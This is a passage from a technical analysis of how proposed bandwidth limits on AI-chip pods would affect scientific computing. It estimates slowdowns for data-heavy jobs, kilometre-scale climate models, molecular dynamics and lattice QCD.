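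On two older US machines, small jobs also used few of the processor hours. Jobs that needed less than one node made up about 18% of all jobs on Stampede and 15% on Lonestar4 in early 2014, according to *An Analysis of Node Sharing on HPC Clusters using XDMoD/TACC Stats*. University centres typically run a much larger proportion of small jobs, so they would lose less under a limit.

As a reasonable first estimate, jobs using about half of the machine time at a general-purpose centre like NERSC could run inside single pods with little loss. Estimating from job size alone probably gives too low a figure, because users sometimes bundle many independent runs into one large job. Supercomputers also do a lot of grid work. ATLAS, one of the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, used more than a quarter of the node-hours on Perlmutter's CPU nodes in November 2022, judging by the job names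 that Li and colleagues examined.

Jobs that fit in a pod can still waste part of it. Two 40-GPU jobs need two 72-GPU racks and leave 32 GPUs unused in each. A scheduler can fill the gaps with one-node jobs, but these are short and take up little machine time in total, so there may not always be enough of them.

### Getting data in and out

Moving a terabyte through an ordinary 400 Gb/s port takes 20 seconds. At 1 Gb/s it takes about 2.2 hours, and at 1 Mb/s about 93 days. A bandwidth limit can therefore make a job impractical even if its pieces never exchange data with each other, because they may still have to load large inputs or send out large results.

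A pod's chips stay busy only if computing on the data takes at least as long as transferring it. A 72-GPU rack with a 1 Gb/s link therefore needs at least 160 GPU-hours of work per terabyte, or about ten minutes on one GPU for each gigabyte. A pod of 128 H100s with a 1 Mb/s link needs at least 284,000 GPU-hours per terabyte, or 12 days on one GPU for each gigabyte. Input and output can travel at the same time because the limits apply separately in each direction, so the minimum computing time depends on the larger of the two.

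Grid computing moves more data than its independence suggests. According to a presentation from the nuclear research institute JINR (2025), the WLCG transfers 60 GB/s on average while 1.2 million cores are running. OSPool's data network delivered over 120 PB to its jobs in a year, as Cartwright and colleagues report. Dividing by the computing done gives a rate per core:

| Work | Data per core | Cores that 1 Gb/s can supply | Cores that 1 Mb/s can supply |
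|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of simulated events (Habib and colleagues) | 30 KB/s | about 4,200 | 4 |
| WLCG transfers between sites (JINR) | 50 KB/s | 2,500 | 2 to 3 |
| OSPool (Cartwright and colleagues) | 98 KB/s | about 1,300 | 1 |

These rates are probably underestimates. TRIUMF (2024), Canada's particle accelerator centre, reports WLCG transfers of 260 PB a month, or an average of 100 GB/s, and CERN reports peaks above 260 GB/s. The OSPool figure also omits files that travel outside the data network, which account for up to a quarter of all bytes.

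If the same work moved to GPUs, the effect of a limit would depend on how many cores each GPU replaced. Under the rack pod limit, each GPU's share of the link is 1.7 MB/s, enough to supply event reconstruction on about 58 cores. A GPU program that ran faster than those cores would have to wait for data. Under the 128-chip pod limit, each GPU gets about 1 KB/s, far too little to supply even one core.

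Sequence analysis would probably do worse. The raw data for one human genome is typically around 100 GB. If eight GPUs can analyse it in half an hour, a 72-GPU rack could process 432 genomes a day, but a 1 Gb/s link would deliver only 108. At 1 Mb/s, a single genome would take more than nine days to arrive. In forecast ensembles, most of the data flows out rather than in. If each member writes 200 GB, its output would take 27 minutes to leave the pod at 1 Gb/s, which may be acceptable, but over 18 days at 1 Mb/s.

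Storage inside each pod, which checkpoints already require, would help here too. Slides from the Spanish research centre CIEMAT (2025) give a bandwidth of around 1 Tb/s between storage and computing nodes within a WLCG site, compared with 100 Gb/s for links between sites. If a regulator left the storage outside the pod's boundary, that 1 Tb/s would fall to 1 Gb/s or less. With the storage inside, users would need to make the slow transfer only once and could then analyse the same data as often as they like. This would suit the planned "analysis facilities" for the Large Hadron Collider, which Litmaath says will need fast local storage and networks so that input doesn't become the bottleneck. It would help much less with genomes, since each one is new data that a laboratory may analyse only once.

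People could also carry the data in on drives. A 20 TB drive holds as much as a 1 Mb/s link delivers in five years. But the same drive could carry a large model's training updates from one pod to another, so an agreement that allowed drives would need inspectors to check them. A rule that drives could enter a pod but never leave would be safer, because they couldn't carry updates out. It would help sequence analysis, whose results are much smaller than its input, but not simulations that produce most of their data inside the pod.

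## Global weather and climate models

A global weather or climate model is a tightly coupled program, and the highest-resolution versions no longer fit in one pod. A weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and simulates about the next ten days. A climate model uses much the same equations to simulate decades, and usually includes the ocean. Many of these models now run on GPUs, so a limit on AI chips would apply to them.

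### What a model exchanges at each step

A global weather or climate model covers the globe with a grid and stacks perhaps 90 layers on each cell to form a column of air. ICON, a model from German and Swiss institutions, has 336 million columns when the cells are 1.25 km across. On a machine made of pods, each pod would compute one compact patch of columns.

Clouds, rain and radiation act mostly vertically within a column, so the program can compute them without data from neighbouring columns. Wind and pressure waves move sideways, so the part of the program that computes them, called the dynamical core, needs a halo exchange with the neighbouring patches. *Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON* (Bianco, Ehrengruber and colleagues, 2026) describes a core that splits each time step into shorter substeps, typically five, and exchanges boundary values along the way. The ocean changes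 more slowly, and in the paper's 2.5 km setup it takes a step every 120 simulated seconds, compared with every 20 for the atmosphere.

### Why grid spacing matters and what it costs

A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometres across. A model with cells of 10 to 100 km can't represent the rising air inside the storm, so it has to estimate the air's average effect with a formula. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SD3*, report that the resulting errors in tropical rainfall are often larger than the climate change signal. They say that simulating such storms directly requires a grid spacing below 4 km.

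A finer grid removes some of a model's errors but not all of them. SCREAM, a US model with a 3.25 km grid, captures several kinds of extreme weather, including tropical cyclones, and avoids many of the biases of coarser models. But *SCREAM DYAMOND Overview* reports that it still produces a false southern branch of the tropical rain belt. Liang and colleagues write that a 3 km grid is fine enough only for deep storm clouds, and that shallow clouds would need a grid of 10 to 100 metres.

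Halving the grid spacing takes about eight times as much computing. It doubles the number of columns in each horizontal direction and halves the time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if a wave can cross more than about one cell per step. The number of layers stays the same. *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2* (2025) found that the computing required by a French atmosphere model roughly followed this cube law from 25 km down to 1.3 km. Memory grows only fourfold. Halo traffic per simulated day also grows fourfold, because each patch has twice as many cells along its edge and exchanges them twice as often.

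Climate modellers commonly aim to simulate one year per day of computing, which E3SM (2023), the US project behind SCREAM, calls a longstanding goal. At that speed, a 30-year projection takes a month. Slower runs are still useful. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) consider 30 simulated days per day enough to study the daily cycle easily. They say simulations of several decades start to become practical at around 300 simulated days per day.

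### The fastest runs so far

The figures for SCREAM, NICAM (a Japanese model) and ICON come from Klocke and colleagues, and those for SD3 (a Chinese model) come from Liang and colleagues. The last column gives each model's estimated speed on the same machine with a 1.25 km grid, based on the cube law.

| Model | Machine and chips | Grid | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
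| SCREAM | Frontier, 32,768 AMD GPUs | 3.25 km | 458 | 26 |
| NICAM | Fugaku, 40,960 nodes with ordinary processors | 3.5 km | about 365 | 17 |
| ICON | Alps, 8,192 Nvidia GH200s | 1.25 km | 91.8 | 92 |
| ICON | JUPITER, 20,480 Nvidia GH200s | 1.25 km | 145.7 | 146 |
| SD3 | a new Chinese supercomputer, 24,576 GPUs | 1.5 km | 205.7 | 119 |

SD3 would probably be slower than ICON on an equal grid, and ICON also simulated a full ocean and the carbon cycle. Liang and colleagues' claim that SD3 surpasses ICON is better supported for sustained operation. A version of SD3 has produced two ten-day forecasts a day since 2021, whereas ICON's benchmark covered three simulated hours.

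The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports a four-month simulation at 1 km on its Summit supercomputer, using the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's routine forecasts used a 9 km grid at the time. Destination Earth, a European Commission programme, uses IFS and ICON for climate projections. It runs them at about 5 km and 0.6 simulated years per day, according to the Quantum Zeitgeist news report *ECMWF Team Submits Kilometre-Scale Climate Model for Gordon Bell Prize*.

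### Time spent on communication

Klocke and colleagues don't report communication time separately for ICON, but smaller models give an idea of it. *New High Performance GPGPU Code Transformation Framework* (2018) measured a regional Japanese weather model with a 2 km grid, where communication took 18.7% of the run time on 24 GPUs and 38% on 48. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026) reports that communication and duplicated halo work took about 33% of each step in an ocean model on four GPUs.

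The share of time spent on communication grows with the number of chips, because each chip has less to compute between exchanges. SD3 ran only about three times as fast on eight times as many GPUs, which Liang and colleagues attribute mainly to communication. ICON ran 4.5 times as fast on ten times as many chips. The type of communication matters too. *Performance and scaling of the LFRic weather and climate model* (2024) reports tests that kept the work per core constant while adding nodes. The time for halo exchanges rose only slightly, and almost all the extra time on one machine went into collective communication such as global sums.

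These percentages can't be used directly in the slowdown formula, because most of that traffic would stay inside a pod. With a share of 38% and a link about 26,000 times slower, the formula gives a slowdown of almost 10,000 times, which is far too high.

### A 1.25 km model under the pod limits

ICON's run on JUPITER used 20,480 chips, exactly 160 pods of 128. The traffic per pod follows from figures that Klocke and colleagues publish:

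1. Each pod gets 2.1 million columns. If the patch is a square, about 5,800 of them lie along its edge.
2. Each column has 90 levels and 12.5 variables per level (wind components count as 1.5). At 8 bytes per value, that is 9 KB.
3. One exchange of the whole edge is therefore about 52 MB.
4. A step covers 10 simulated seconds. At 145.7 simulated days per day, the machine completes a step every 0.069 seconds.

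So each pod sends about 760 MB/s, six times the rack pod limit and about 6,000 times the 128-chip pod limit. At the target of one simulated year per day, the rate would be 1.9 GB/s, 15 times the rack pod limit and 15,000 times the 128-chip pod limit. On JUPITER itself, a pod's 128 ports, at 200 Gb/s each, could send the 52 MB for each step in 16 microseconds, or 0.02% of the step time.

The estimate assumes one exchange per step, which is probably too few. Exchanging every variable in each of the five substeps would make the traffic five times as high. The real figure is likely in between, since not every variable has to be exchanged in every substep. Where the table gives a range, the higher speed assumes that communication overlaps fully with computing.

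| | Transfer time per step | Simulated days per day | Time for one simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | negligible | 146 | 2.5 days |
| Rack pod limit, one exchange per step | 0.42 s | 21 to 24 | 15 to 18 days |
| Rack pod limit, five exchanges | 2.1 s | 4.6 to 4.8 | 76 to 79 days |
| 128-chip pod limit, one exchange | 7 min | 0.024 | 42 years |
| 128-chip pod limit, five exchanges | 35 min | 0.005 | 209 years |

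Under the rack pod limit, the slowdown factor is 6 to 7 with one exchange and about 30 with five. This is a severe slowdown, but the model would still be of some use for research. Under the 128-chip pod limit, the simulated weather would develop at least 42 times more slowly than real weather.

A few corrections roughly cancel out. At the earlier estimate of 180 H100s per rack, about 114 GB200 racks would match the 160 pods, and each rack's larger patch would take about a fifth longer to exchange. The ocean would add about another fifth to the traffic. But SD3 stores most of its heavily used variables in 4 bytes instead of 8, and doing the same in ICON would halve the transfer. Faster chips would hardly help, because the link alone limits the model to 24 simulated days per real day.

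Klocke and colleagues also describe a production run that JUPITER could finish in a little less than half a year. It would consist of six 30-year simulations, three for each of two warming scenarios, and each simulation would use 4,096 chips, or 32 pods. Under the rack pod limit, the set would take about three years with one exchange per step and 14 years with five. At the $1.32 per chip-hour estimated earlier for GB200s, the computing cost would rise from about $140 million to between $800 million and $940 million, even with one exchange per step. Probably nobody would pay that, so the projections would either not be made or be made on a coarser grid with less detail.

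### Spectral models

IFS would fare worse than ICON because it represents the atmosphere partly as waves around the whole globe and converts between waves and grid points at every step, which takes all-to-all communication. *Performance report and optimized implementation of Weather & Climate Dwarfs* (2019) concluded from a profile of IFS that communication bandwidth is the main obstacle for such models and that computing the conversion matters less.

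Dueben, Wedi and colleagues (2020), in *Global Simulations of the Atmosphere at 1.45 km Grid-Spacing*, ran IFS with up to 137 levels. A grid that fine has about 240 million columns, so a single variable on 137 levels takes 266 GB at 8 bytes per value. Spread over 160 pods, each pod would have to send 1.65 GB every time the program rearranged that variable, which takes 13 seconds at 1 Gb/s and 3.7 hours at 1 Mb/s. IFS has to move several variables more than once per step, whereas ICON can exchange the edge values of all its variables in 0.42 seconds at 1 Gb/s.

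Lossy compression might help, and *Toward GPU-Resident Climate Models* (2026) studies its feasibility for this bottleneck. But even a tenfold reduction would leave IFS well behind ICON under either limit, so a regulator who tested only a halo-exchange model would underestimate the harm to ECMWF.

### Falling back to a single pod

The 1.25 km ICON would not fit in a single pod, because a running model needs much more memory than its state takes up. Klocke and colleagues put the full state, including ocean and land, at 8 TiB (8.8 TB), which is less than the roughly 10 TB of fast memory in a pod of 128 H100s or the 13.5 TB in a rack. But the smallest part of JUPITER that could hold the running model was 2,048 chips, which have 197 TB of fast memory between them, equivalent to about 19 pods of H100s or 15 racks.

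The number of columns, and so roughly the memory, is inversely proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so a rack could hold ICON at about 4.8 km and a pod of 128 H100s at about 5.5 km. Both are slightly too coarse to simulate thunderstorms directly, which requires a spacing of 4 km or less. Better programming might reduce memory use enough to reach 4 km. ICON would fit in a rack at that spacing if its developers cut memory use by 30%, and in the H100 pod if they cut it by nearly half. SD3, for example, limits memory use by processing radiation in small blocks of the grid, so that the temporary data never fills the memory.

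The 1.25 km model ran at 32.7 simulated days per day on 2,048 chips. A 5 km model on 128 of the same chips has the same number of columns per chip and can take time steps four times as long, so it should run at a reasonable speed of about 130 simulated days per day. A 30-year projection would then take about 12 weeks on one pod, and a centre with many pods could run a different scenario on each.

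Liang and colleagues report that many international climate comparisons still use grids of about 25 km, so this fallback to a single pod would be an improvement for most groups. The few centres working at 1 to 3 km would be worse off, as would anyone who would have used their results, which include local rainfall extremes and the strongest tropical cyclones, whose intensity coarser models underestimate.

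Weather forecasts have tight deadlines, but they cover only about ten days and can use a finer grid over the region they serve. SD3's daily forecasts use a stretched grid, with 2.5 km spacing over China and 6 km on average worldwide. The grid has 14 million columns and would need at most about 12 TB of memory, judging by the smallest SD3 runs that Liang and colleagues report. It would therefore fit in a rack, and probably in the H100 pod too. Based on the same runs, a ten-day forecast would take about three hours on 128 of their GPUs. That is probably fast enough for a national weather service, though its forecasts for other continents would be coarser.

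Putting a price on the lost detail is harder. Liang and colleagues say that power companies in 18 countries use SD3's forecasts to bid in electricity markets and balance their grids, and they also mention uses in transport and farming. They don't estimate what these uses are worth in money or how much of that value depends on the finer grid. An analyst would need to compare the decisions users make with 2.5 km and 5 km forecasts of the same weather. Multiplying the total value of weather forecasting by a slowdown factor would greatly exaggerate the loss, because forecasts on a coarser grid would still provide most of that value.

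### Moving back to ordinary processors

The three reference limits apply to AI chips, so climate centres could also go back to machines without them. NICAM ran on about a quarter of Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Rescaled to 1.25 km, its speed would be 17 simulated days per day, not far below the 21 to 24 that ICON might reach on 20,480 GPUs under the rack pod limit. Under the 128-chip pod limit, ordinary processors would be hundreds of times faster.

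*Global kilometer-scale climate simulations* (2026) describes a 124-year simulation at 2.6 km, made for French climate services with the ARP-GEM2 model. At 1.3 km, the model simulates 46 days per day per thousand processor cores. This speed suggests that efficient code can make up for a lot of missing hardware.

Switching to ordinary processors would mainly require more energy and new machines. Klocke and colleagues compared ICON runs at 10 km and found that ordinary processors used about four times as much energy as GPUs for the same work. Centres that have already rewritten their models for GPUs would also lose part of that investment. Still, this option caps the loss from a limit. If a simulation would cost more on GPUs under the limit than on ordinary processors, the loss should be estimated from the cost on ordinary processors.

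### AI weather models as a substitute

Someone defending a strict limit might reply that weather forecasting no longer needs large machines. An AI weather model learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then predicts those changes repeatedly to produce a forecast. Once trained, it can produce a forecast in minutes on one or a few GPUs, so neither pod limit would slow it down.

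The reply is a good one for the large-scale weather pattern a week or more ahead. SD3's operators now combine AI forecasts with an ensemble of their own 12 km simulations and use the result to steer the model. Over 730 forecasts between March 2025 and February 2026, this method kept the correlation with the observed pattern above 0.6 at day ten and beat both ECMWF's IFS and the US global model at every lead time. The comparison comes from the company that sells the forecasts, and it doesn't show how much of the gain is due to AI. But the combined system would still run under either limit, because SD3 at 12 km needs as few as 48 GPUs.

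AI models at storm scale are newer. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) presents STRATA, which imitates SCREAM. One STRATA step covers ten simulated minutes and replaces 64 substeps of SCREAM's dynamical core. STRATA uses 24 vertical levels instead of 128. At 4 bytes per value, one variable for the whole planet takes 2.4 GB, so dozens of such variables would fit easily in a pod.

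STRATA still needs a physical model to learn from. Its training data are three simulations from SCREAM, a program for very large machines. E3SM's 40-day runs on Summit, for example, used 6,144 GPUs each. Most AI weather models depend on physical models less directly. They train on reanalyses, which use a physical model to turn decades of scattered observations into a complete record, and their forecasts usually start from an analysis made the same way.

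The simulations that supply training data can be short, and one of STRATA's three covers 14 days. At 1.25 km, ICON could produce 14 days of data under the rack pod limit in less than a day with one exchange per step, or in about three days with five exchanges. Under the 128-chip pod limit, it would need at least a year and a half. AI developers could therefore still generate useful new training data under the rack pod limit, but the 128-chip limit would largely restrict them to existing data, coarser grids and whatever ordinary processors can produce.

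Physical models are harder to replace with AI for climate projections than for weather forecasts. An AI model trained on the weather of recent decades has no examples of a world three degrees warmer, and there are no observations of such a world to check it against. Physical models also contain formulas tuned to the present climate, but their core equations of motion hold in any climate. STRATA's developers relied on this property when they kept one SCREAM simulation as training data despite doubts about how well its starting conditions matched its sea-surface temperatures, because SCREAM's physics works consistently with any combination of the two. Developers of an AI model for a warmer world could likewise run SCREAM with warmer seas and train on the output. They would need such runs for each kind of climate they wanted to cover, plus further runs long enough to check that the AI model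 stays accurate over decades.

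## Molecular dynamics and lattice QCD

Molecular dynamics simulates how the atoms of a protein or a material move. Lattice QCD calculates how quarks bind into protons and other particles. Both fields are among the largest users of public supercomputers, and both need fast chips because each step in their long runs depends on the one before. A pod limit would barely affect most molecular dynamics users, because they can't make good use of more than a few dozen chips at once. It would affect lattice QCD much more, but in only one of its two stages.

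### Why protein simulations use few chips

A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only one or two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). At 2 femtoseconds per step, simulating a microsecond takes 500 million steps, and many biological processes take milliseconds.

Most of the forces act between atoms within about a nanometre of each other, so GPUs that each handle one region of space need only a halo exchange to compute them. Electric forces reach much further. Programs usually compute the long-range part with particle-mesh Ewald, which spreads the charges over a grid and uses Fourier transforms. The transforms require all-to-all communication at nearly every step.

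The messages are small but frequent. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that GROMACS, a widely used package, completes a step in 100 to 200 microseconds at its fastest. In that time the GPUs must send atom positions to their neighbours, compute forces and send some of those forces back. Doijade and colleagues let the GPUs start these transfers themselves instead of waiting for the host processor. On four H100s, this raised the speed of a 45,000-atom simulation from 1,126 to 1,649 nanoseconds of simulated time per day. The links were no faster, so the gain came from removing delays.

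Extra GPUs soon stop helping, because each one has too little to compute. In these tests, speed peaked at around 20,000 atoms per GPU:

| Atoms | GPUs (H100) | Simulated nanoseconds per day |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 4 | 1,649 |
| 180,000 | 8 | 1,249 |
| 360,000 | 8 | 910 |
| 720,000 | 32 | 1,103 |
| 23 million | 1,152 | 716 |

A GB200 rack shows the same pattern even though NVLink connects all its chips. Going from 4 to 32 GPUs made a run of 720,000 atoms only about 2.6 times as fast.

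Studies of biological molecules commonly simulate tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms. At 20,000 atoms per GPU, a run of up to about 160,000 atoms is fastest within one eight-GPU node. In the Perlmutter records described earlier, 85% of GPU jobs used a single node. The records don't separate molecular dynamics from other fields, but its single-node share is probably at least as high. NAMD and LAMMPS, two other common packages, run at different speeds but also slow down when each GPU has too few atoms.

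### What the pod limits would cost molecular dynamics

By the same rule, a pod of 128 H100s can simulate about 2.6 million atoms at close to top speed, and a rack of 72 GPUs about 1.4 million. Neither limit would slow smaller runs.

The 23-million-atom run used nine pods' worth of H100s. On a single pod, each GPU would have 180,000 atoms, and smaller runs with that load reach roughly 330 nanoseconds per day. The simulation would therefore take a little over twice as long, but use only about a quarter as many chip-hours. A rack would do about as well, going by the GB200 measurements. Memory isn't a problem, because the positions, velocities and forces of 23 million atoms take up less than 1 GB.

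Even this may overstate the loss, because the benchmark replaced the long-range Fourier calculation with a simpler approximation to isolate the halo exchange. A run that included the Fourier calculation would probably gain less from the extra pods, and so lose less without them.

Splitting the simulation across several pods would be pointless over the slow links. In a step of 200 microseconds, a 1 Gb/s link can carry 25 KB, enough for the coordinates of about 2,000 atoms. A 1 Mb/s link can carry the coordinates of two atoms. If the 23 million atoms fill a cube at the density of water, a layer 1.2 nanometres deep along one face contains about 450,000 atoms. Sending their coordinates would take 43 milliseconds at 1 Gb/s, longer than 200 steps. A faster link wouldn't help much if the throttling device added a millisecond of latency.

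The main exception is materials science, where some simulations track billions of atoms to study how a metal cracks or melts. These simulations can use thousands of GPUs efficiently, so a run that used K pods would take about K times as long on one pod.

### Anton and the millisecond barrier

At 1,649 nanoseconds per day, a 45,000-atom run would need about 20 months to reach a millisecond, with or without a limit. Biologists who need a trajectory that long use Anton, a family of supercomputers that D. E. Shaw Research built only for molecular dynamics. The first machine connected 512 custom chips through its own network. *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* (2009) reports that it could simulate around a millisecond, about a hundred times longer than earlier simulations. In *Anton 3*, Shaw and Moraes say that the third generation was more than 100 times as fast as any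 other supercomputer available in 2021. The paper's subtitle gives its speed as 20 microseconds "before lunch", so a millisecond would take a week or two.

Anton 3 depends heavily on its network. *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022) explains that fast molecular dynamics needs high bandwidth and low latency between nodes, and that neither has improved as quickly as the chips. A pod limit that covered Anton would therefore destroy most of its advantage. But Anton's chips are designed to compute forces between atoms and would be a poor choice for training a language model, so a regulator could exclude Anton from the definition of an AI chip at little risk.

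An exclusion would also matter to users outside the company. *NOW OPEN* (Madrid, 2025), a call for proposals from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, offers biomedical researchers free time on an Anton 3 for non-commercial work. The machine can simulate several million atoms at microseconds of simulated time per day.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

Researchers without access to Anton can often replace one long trajectory with many short ones, as Folding@home does. Suppose a protein takes a millisecond on average to fold, but once folding starts, it takes well under a microsecond. Ten thousand runs of 1 microsecond add up to 10 milliseconds, so about ten of the runs should show the protein folding. The runs are loosely coupled, so the pod limits would hardly slow them.

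If folding goes through several slow stages, no short run will contain the whole process. Researchers then sort the shapes they have seen into groups, count how often the protein moves from one group to another, and calculate the long-term behaviour from those counts. This method, called a Markov state model, can estimate folding rates and the share of time a protein spends in each shape.

The model can't include a shape that no run has reached. It also assumes that the next move depends only on the current group. That assumption fails if the groups are too coarse or if the protein's past still affects its motion after the short run ends. A long continuous trajectory can expose such errors and shows the actual order of events in one molecule. Doijade and colleagues note that users routinely combine many runs but still need fast individual ones. A single pod can provide both for most proteins.

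### How lattice QCD works

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks together through particles called gluons. Lattice QCD replaces continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid. Each site holds 12 complex numbers for the quark field, and each connection between neighbouring sites holds a 3×3 complex matrix for the gluon field.

A lattice QCD calculation has two stages. First, physicists generate an ensemble, a set of typical gluon fields. They use a Markov chain, which produces each field by modifying the previous one, so the fields must be computed in order. They then measure particle masses and other quantities on each field separately. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) reports that physicists generate ensembles on as many nodes as usefully speed up the work, but generally run the measurements on as few nodes as memory allows.

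Both stages spend most of their time solving the Dirac equation, which describes how quarks move through the gluon field. On a grid of 128³×256 sites (128 along each direction of space and 256 in time), the equation has close to 10 billion unknowns. The standard solver, conjugate gradient, starts with a guess and improves it over hundreds or thousands of iterations. Each iteration applies the Dirac operator, which combines every site with its eight neighbours, and then computes sums over the whole lattice to determine how to adjust the guess.

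### Deriving the traffic

The Wilson operator is one common version of the Dirac operator. For a cubic block with L sites along each of its four sides, the traffic in single precision works out as follows:

1. Each site takes 1,320 operations, so the block takes 1,320 × L⁴.
2. The block has eight faces with L³ sites each.
3. Only half of the 12 complex numbers at a boundary site have to be sent. At 8 bytes each, that is 48 bytes.
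4. The block therefore sends 8 × L³ × 48 = 384 × L³ bytes, or 0.29/L bytes per operation.

A GPU that sustains 2 TFLOP/s on a block with L = 32 sends about 18 GB/s.

The constants agree closely with published figures. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues, 2022) and *QCD on the Cell Broadband Engine* (2007) both give 1,320 operations. In *Toward Compute-Bound Lattice-QCD Software*, Grebe (2026) counts 1,368, under 4% more, because he includes a final multiplication and one addition that the others leave out. Boyle and colleagues also measured traffic of 180 GB/s, both directions combined, for a four-GPU node running at 10 TFLOP/s on a 32⁴ block. The formula gives 182 GB/s.

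A whole pod has a larger block and so sends less per operation, but it also computes much faster. With a 32⁴ block on every GPU:

| | 128-chip pod limit | Rack pod limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed at 2 TFLOP/s per GPU | 256 TFLOP/s | 144 TFLOP/s |
| Side of the pod's block | 108 sites | 93 sites |
| Traffic needed, each way | 690 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Traffic allowed, each way | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s |
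| Ratio of needed to allowed | 5.5 million | 3,600 |

An unchanged program would slow down by roughly this ratio. A GB200 would probably sustain more than 2 TFLOP/s, which would make the rack's ratio worse.

Physicists once did lattice QCD over links about this slow. A cluster described in *Better than $1/Mflops sustained* typically achieved 400 Mb/s and lost 30 to 40% of its time to communication even in the best case. But its processors were slow too. *Lattice QCD on PCs?*, from the same period, assumes 1.4 microseconds per site, or just under 1 GFLOP/s. A modern rack does the work of about 150,000 such computers, but the rack pod limit would give it less bandwidth than the paper assumed for a single channel.

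### Measurements mostly fit in one pod

The limits would slow the measurement stage little. A lattice of 96³×192 sites needs about 130 GB for the gluon field, the quark fields going in and out of the operator, and a correction term that many versions add. The solver needs several times that for its working data, but a pod has at least 10 TB. *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025) reports runs on existing ensembles of 64³×192 and 96³×192 sites, with speedups of up to about 240 times over the previous state of the art. Lattices of this size fit comfortably in either pod, and a centre can give each pod different gluon fields to work on.

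Better solvers have also reduced the need for large machines. Multigrid solvers first find an approximate solution on a coarser grid, which quickly removes the errors that conjugate gradient is slowest to correct. In a test on 32 GPUs, *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* found multigrid about 100 times as fast as conjugate gradient at realistic masses for the lightest quarks. Multigrid's coarse grids leave each GPU with little to compute, so latency dominates there, which is another reason to keep a solve inside one pod. Grebe's new multigrid program solves several equations at once, so it can reuse each piece of the gluon field it loads from memory. It finished a batch of solves on a 64³×128 lattice in 93 seconds on a single node of ordinary processors.

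### Ensembles take too long on one pod

Generating an ensemble is much harder to do on a single pod, even when the lattice fits. Boyle and colleagues would ideally use about 10,000 nodes for a lattice of around 256⁴ sites. With four GPUs per node, that is more than 300 pods of 128 GPUs, so a single pod would take about 300 times as long.

One simulation on a 96³×192 lattice takes an estimated 120 exaflop-hours, or 120 hours at a sustained 10¹⁸ operations per second. At 2 TFLOP/s per GPU, a pod of 128 GPUs would need about 54 years. H100s might well run twice as fast, which would cut the time to about 27 years, still far too long.

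### Solvers that communicate less

Lattice physicists have worked for years to reduce communication, because networks have improved more slowly than chips. *2+1 Flavor Domain Wall Fermion QCD Lattices* (2019) describes Summit's 100 GB/s of network bandwidth per node as very little for spreading a solve over 1,024 nodes. Conjugate gradient ran there at 2.93 TFLOP/s per node, about 7% of peak.

One remedy is domain decomposition. Each node solves the equation on its own block as if the neighbouring blocks weren't there, and an outer solver then corrects the errors at the boundaries. *Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011) used this approach because ordinary solvers could run into trouble on as few as ten GPUs. *Solving DWF Dirac Equation Using Multi-splitting Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient with Tensor Cores* (Tu and Jung, 2021) describes a related solver that does more arithmetic on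 each node to reduce traffic between nodes, and that beat conjugate gradient at high node counts. *Gauge-equivariant neural networks as preconditioners in lattice QCD* (2023) tested neural networks that do a similar job without sending data between blocks.

All of these still need an outer solver that communicates, and the proposed limits allow very little communication. One rack can apply the Wilson operator to the whole 128³×256 lattice in about 5 milliseconds. If several racks each take a slab, each has to send 201 MB for its two faces, which takes 1.6 seconds at 1 Gb/s. Adding racks can therefore speed up the run only if fewer than about 1 in 330 applications of the operator need data from another rack. For pods of 128 H100s at 1 Mb/s, the threshold is about 1 in 580,000.

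Changing the Markov chain can save more than changing the solver. Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Domain Wall Fermions*, keep the gluon field fixed near block boundaries while the interior evolves, then shift the blocks so that every part of the lattice evolves. Their small test on a 16³×48 lattice made 12 interior steps for every three that dealt with the boundaries. That four-to-one ratio is useful on an ordinary network but far below 330.

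A method called multilevel integration might let two pods work for days without exchanging anything. It holds a strip of the lattice fixed and generates many versions of the regions on either side independently, then combines every version of one side with every version of the other. For example, 100 versions of each side give 10,000 complete fields. Boyle (2024), in *Advances in algorithms for solvers and gauge generation*, reports that physicists have used the method in trial calculations that include quarks, though it suits Wilson-type operators best. It also needs an initial set of complete fields from an ordinary chain.

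### Splitting the Markov chain

The simplest substitute is to run an independent chain in each pod. Measurements can use fields from any chain, so 50 chains can in principle produce 50 times as many usable fields as one.

Running separate chains is inefficient because each one begins with fields that still depend on its starting point, and physicists have to discard them. Suppose producing these fields takes a tenth of the 54 years in the earlier example. On 50 pods joined at full speed, the whole simulation would take about 13 months. With 50 separate chains, each pod would spend more than five years producing fields to discard and then another year producing useful ones. The simulation would take about six times as long and use about six times as much computing. Discarding fewer fields would be risky, because averaging over more chains reduces random error but not an error they all share.

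A group with an existing ensemble can do much better by copying one of its fields to every pod. A field on a 96³×192 lattice occupies about 98 GB in double precision, so loading it takes 13 minutes at 1 Gb/s and nine days at 1 Mb/s. The copies then only have to run until they are independent of each other. Extending an existing ensemble would therefore be fairly easy under either limit, but starting a new one on a larger or finer lattice would not.

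### Fine lattices

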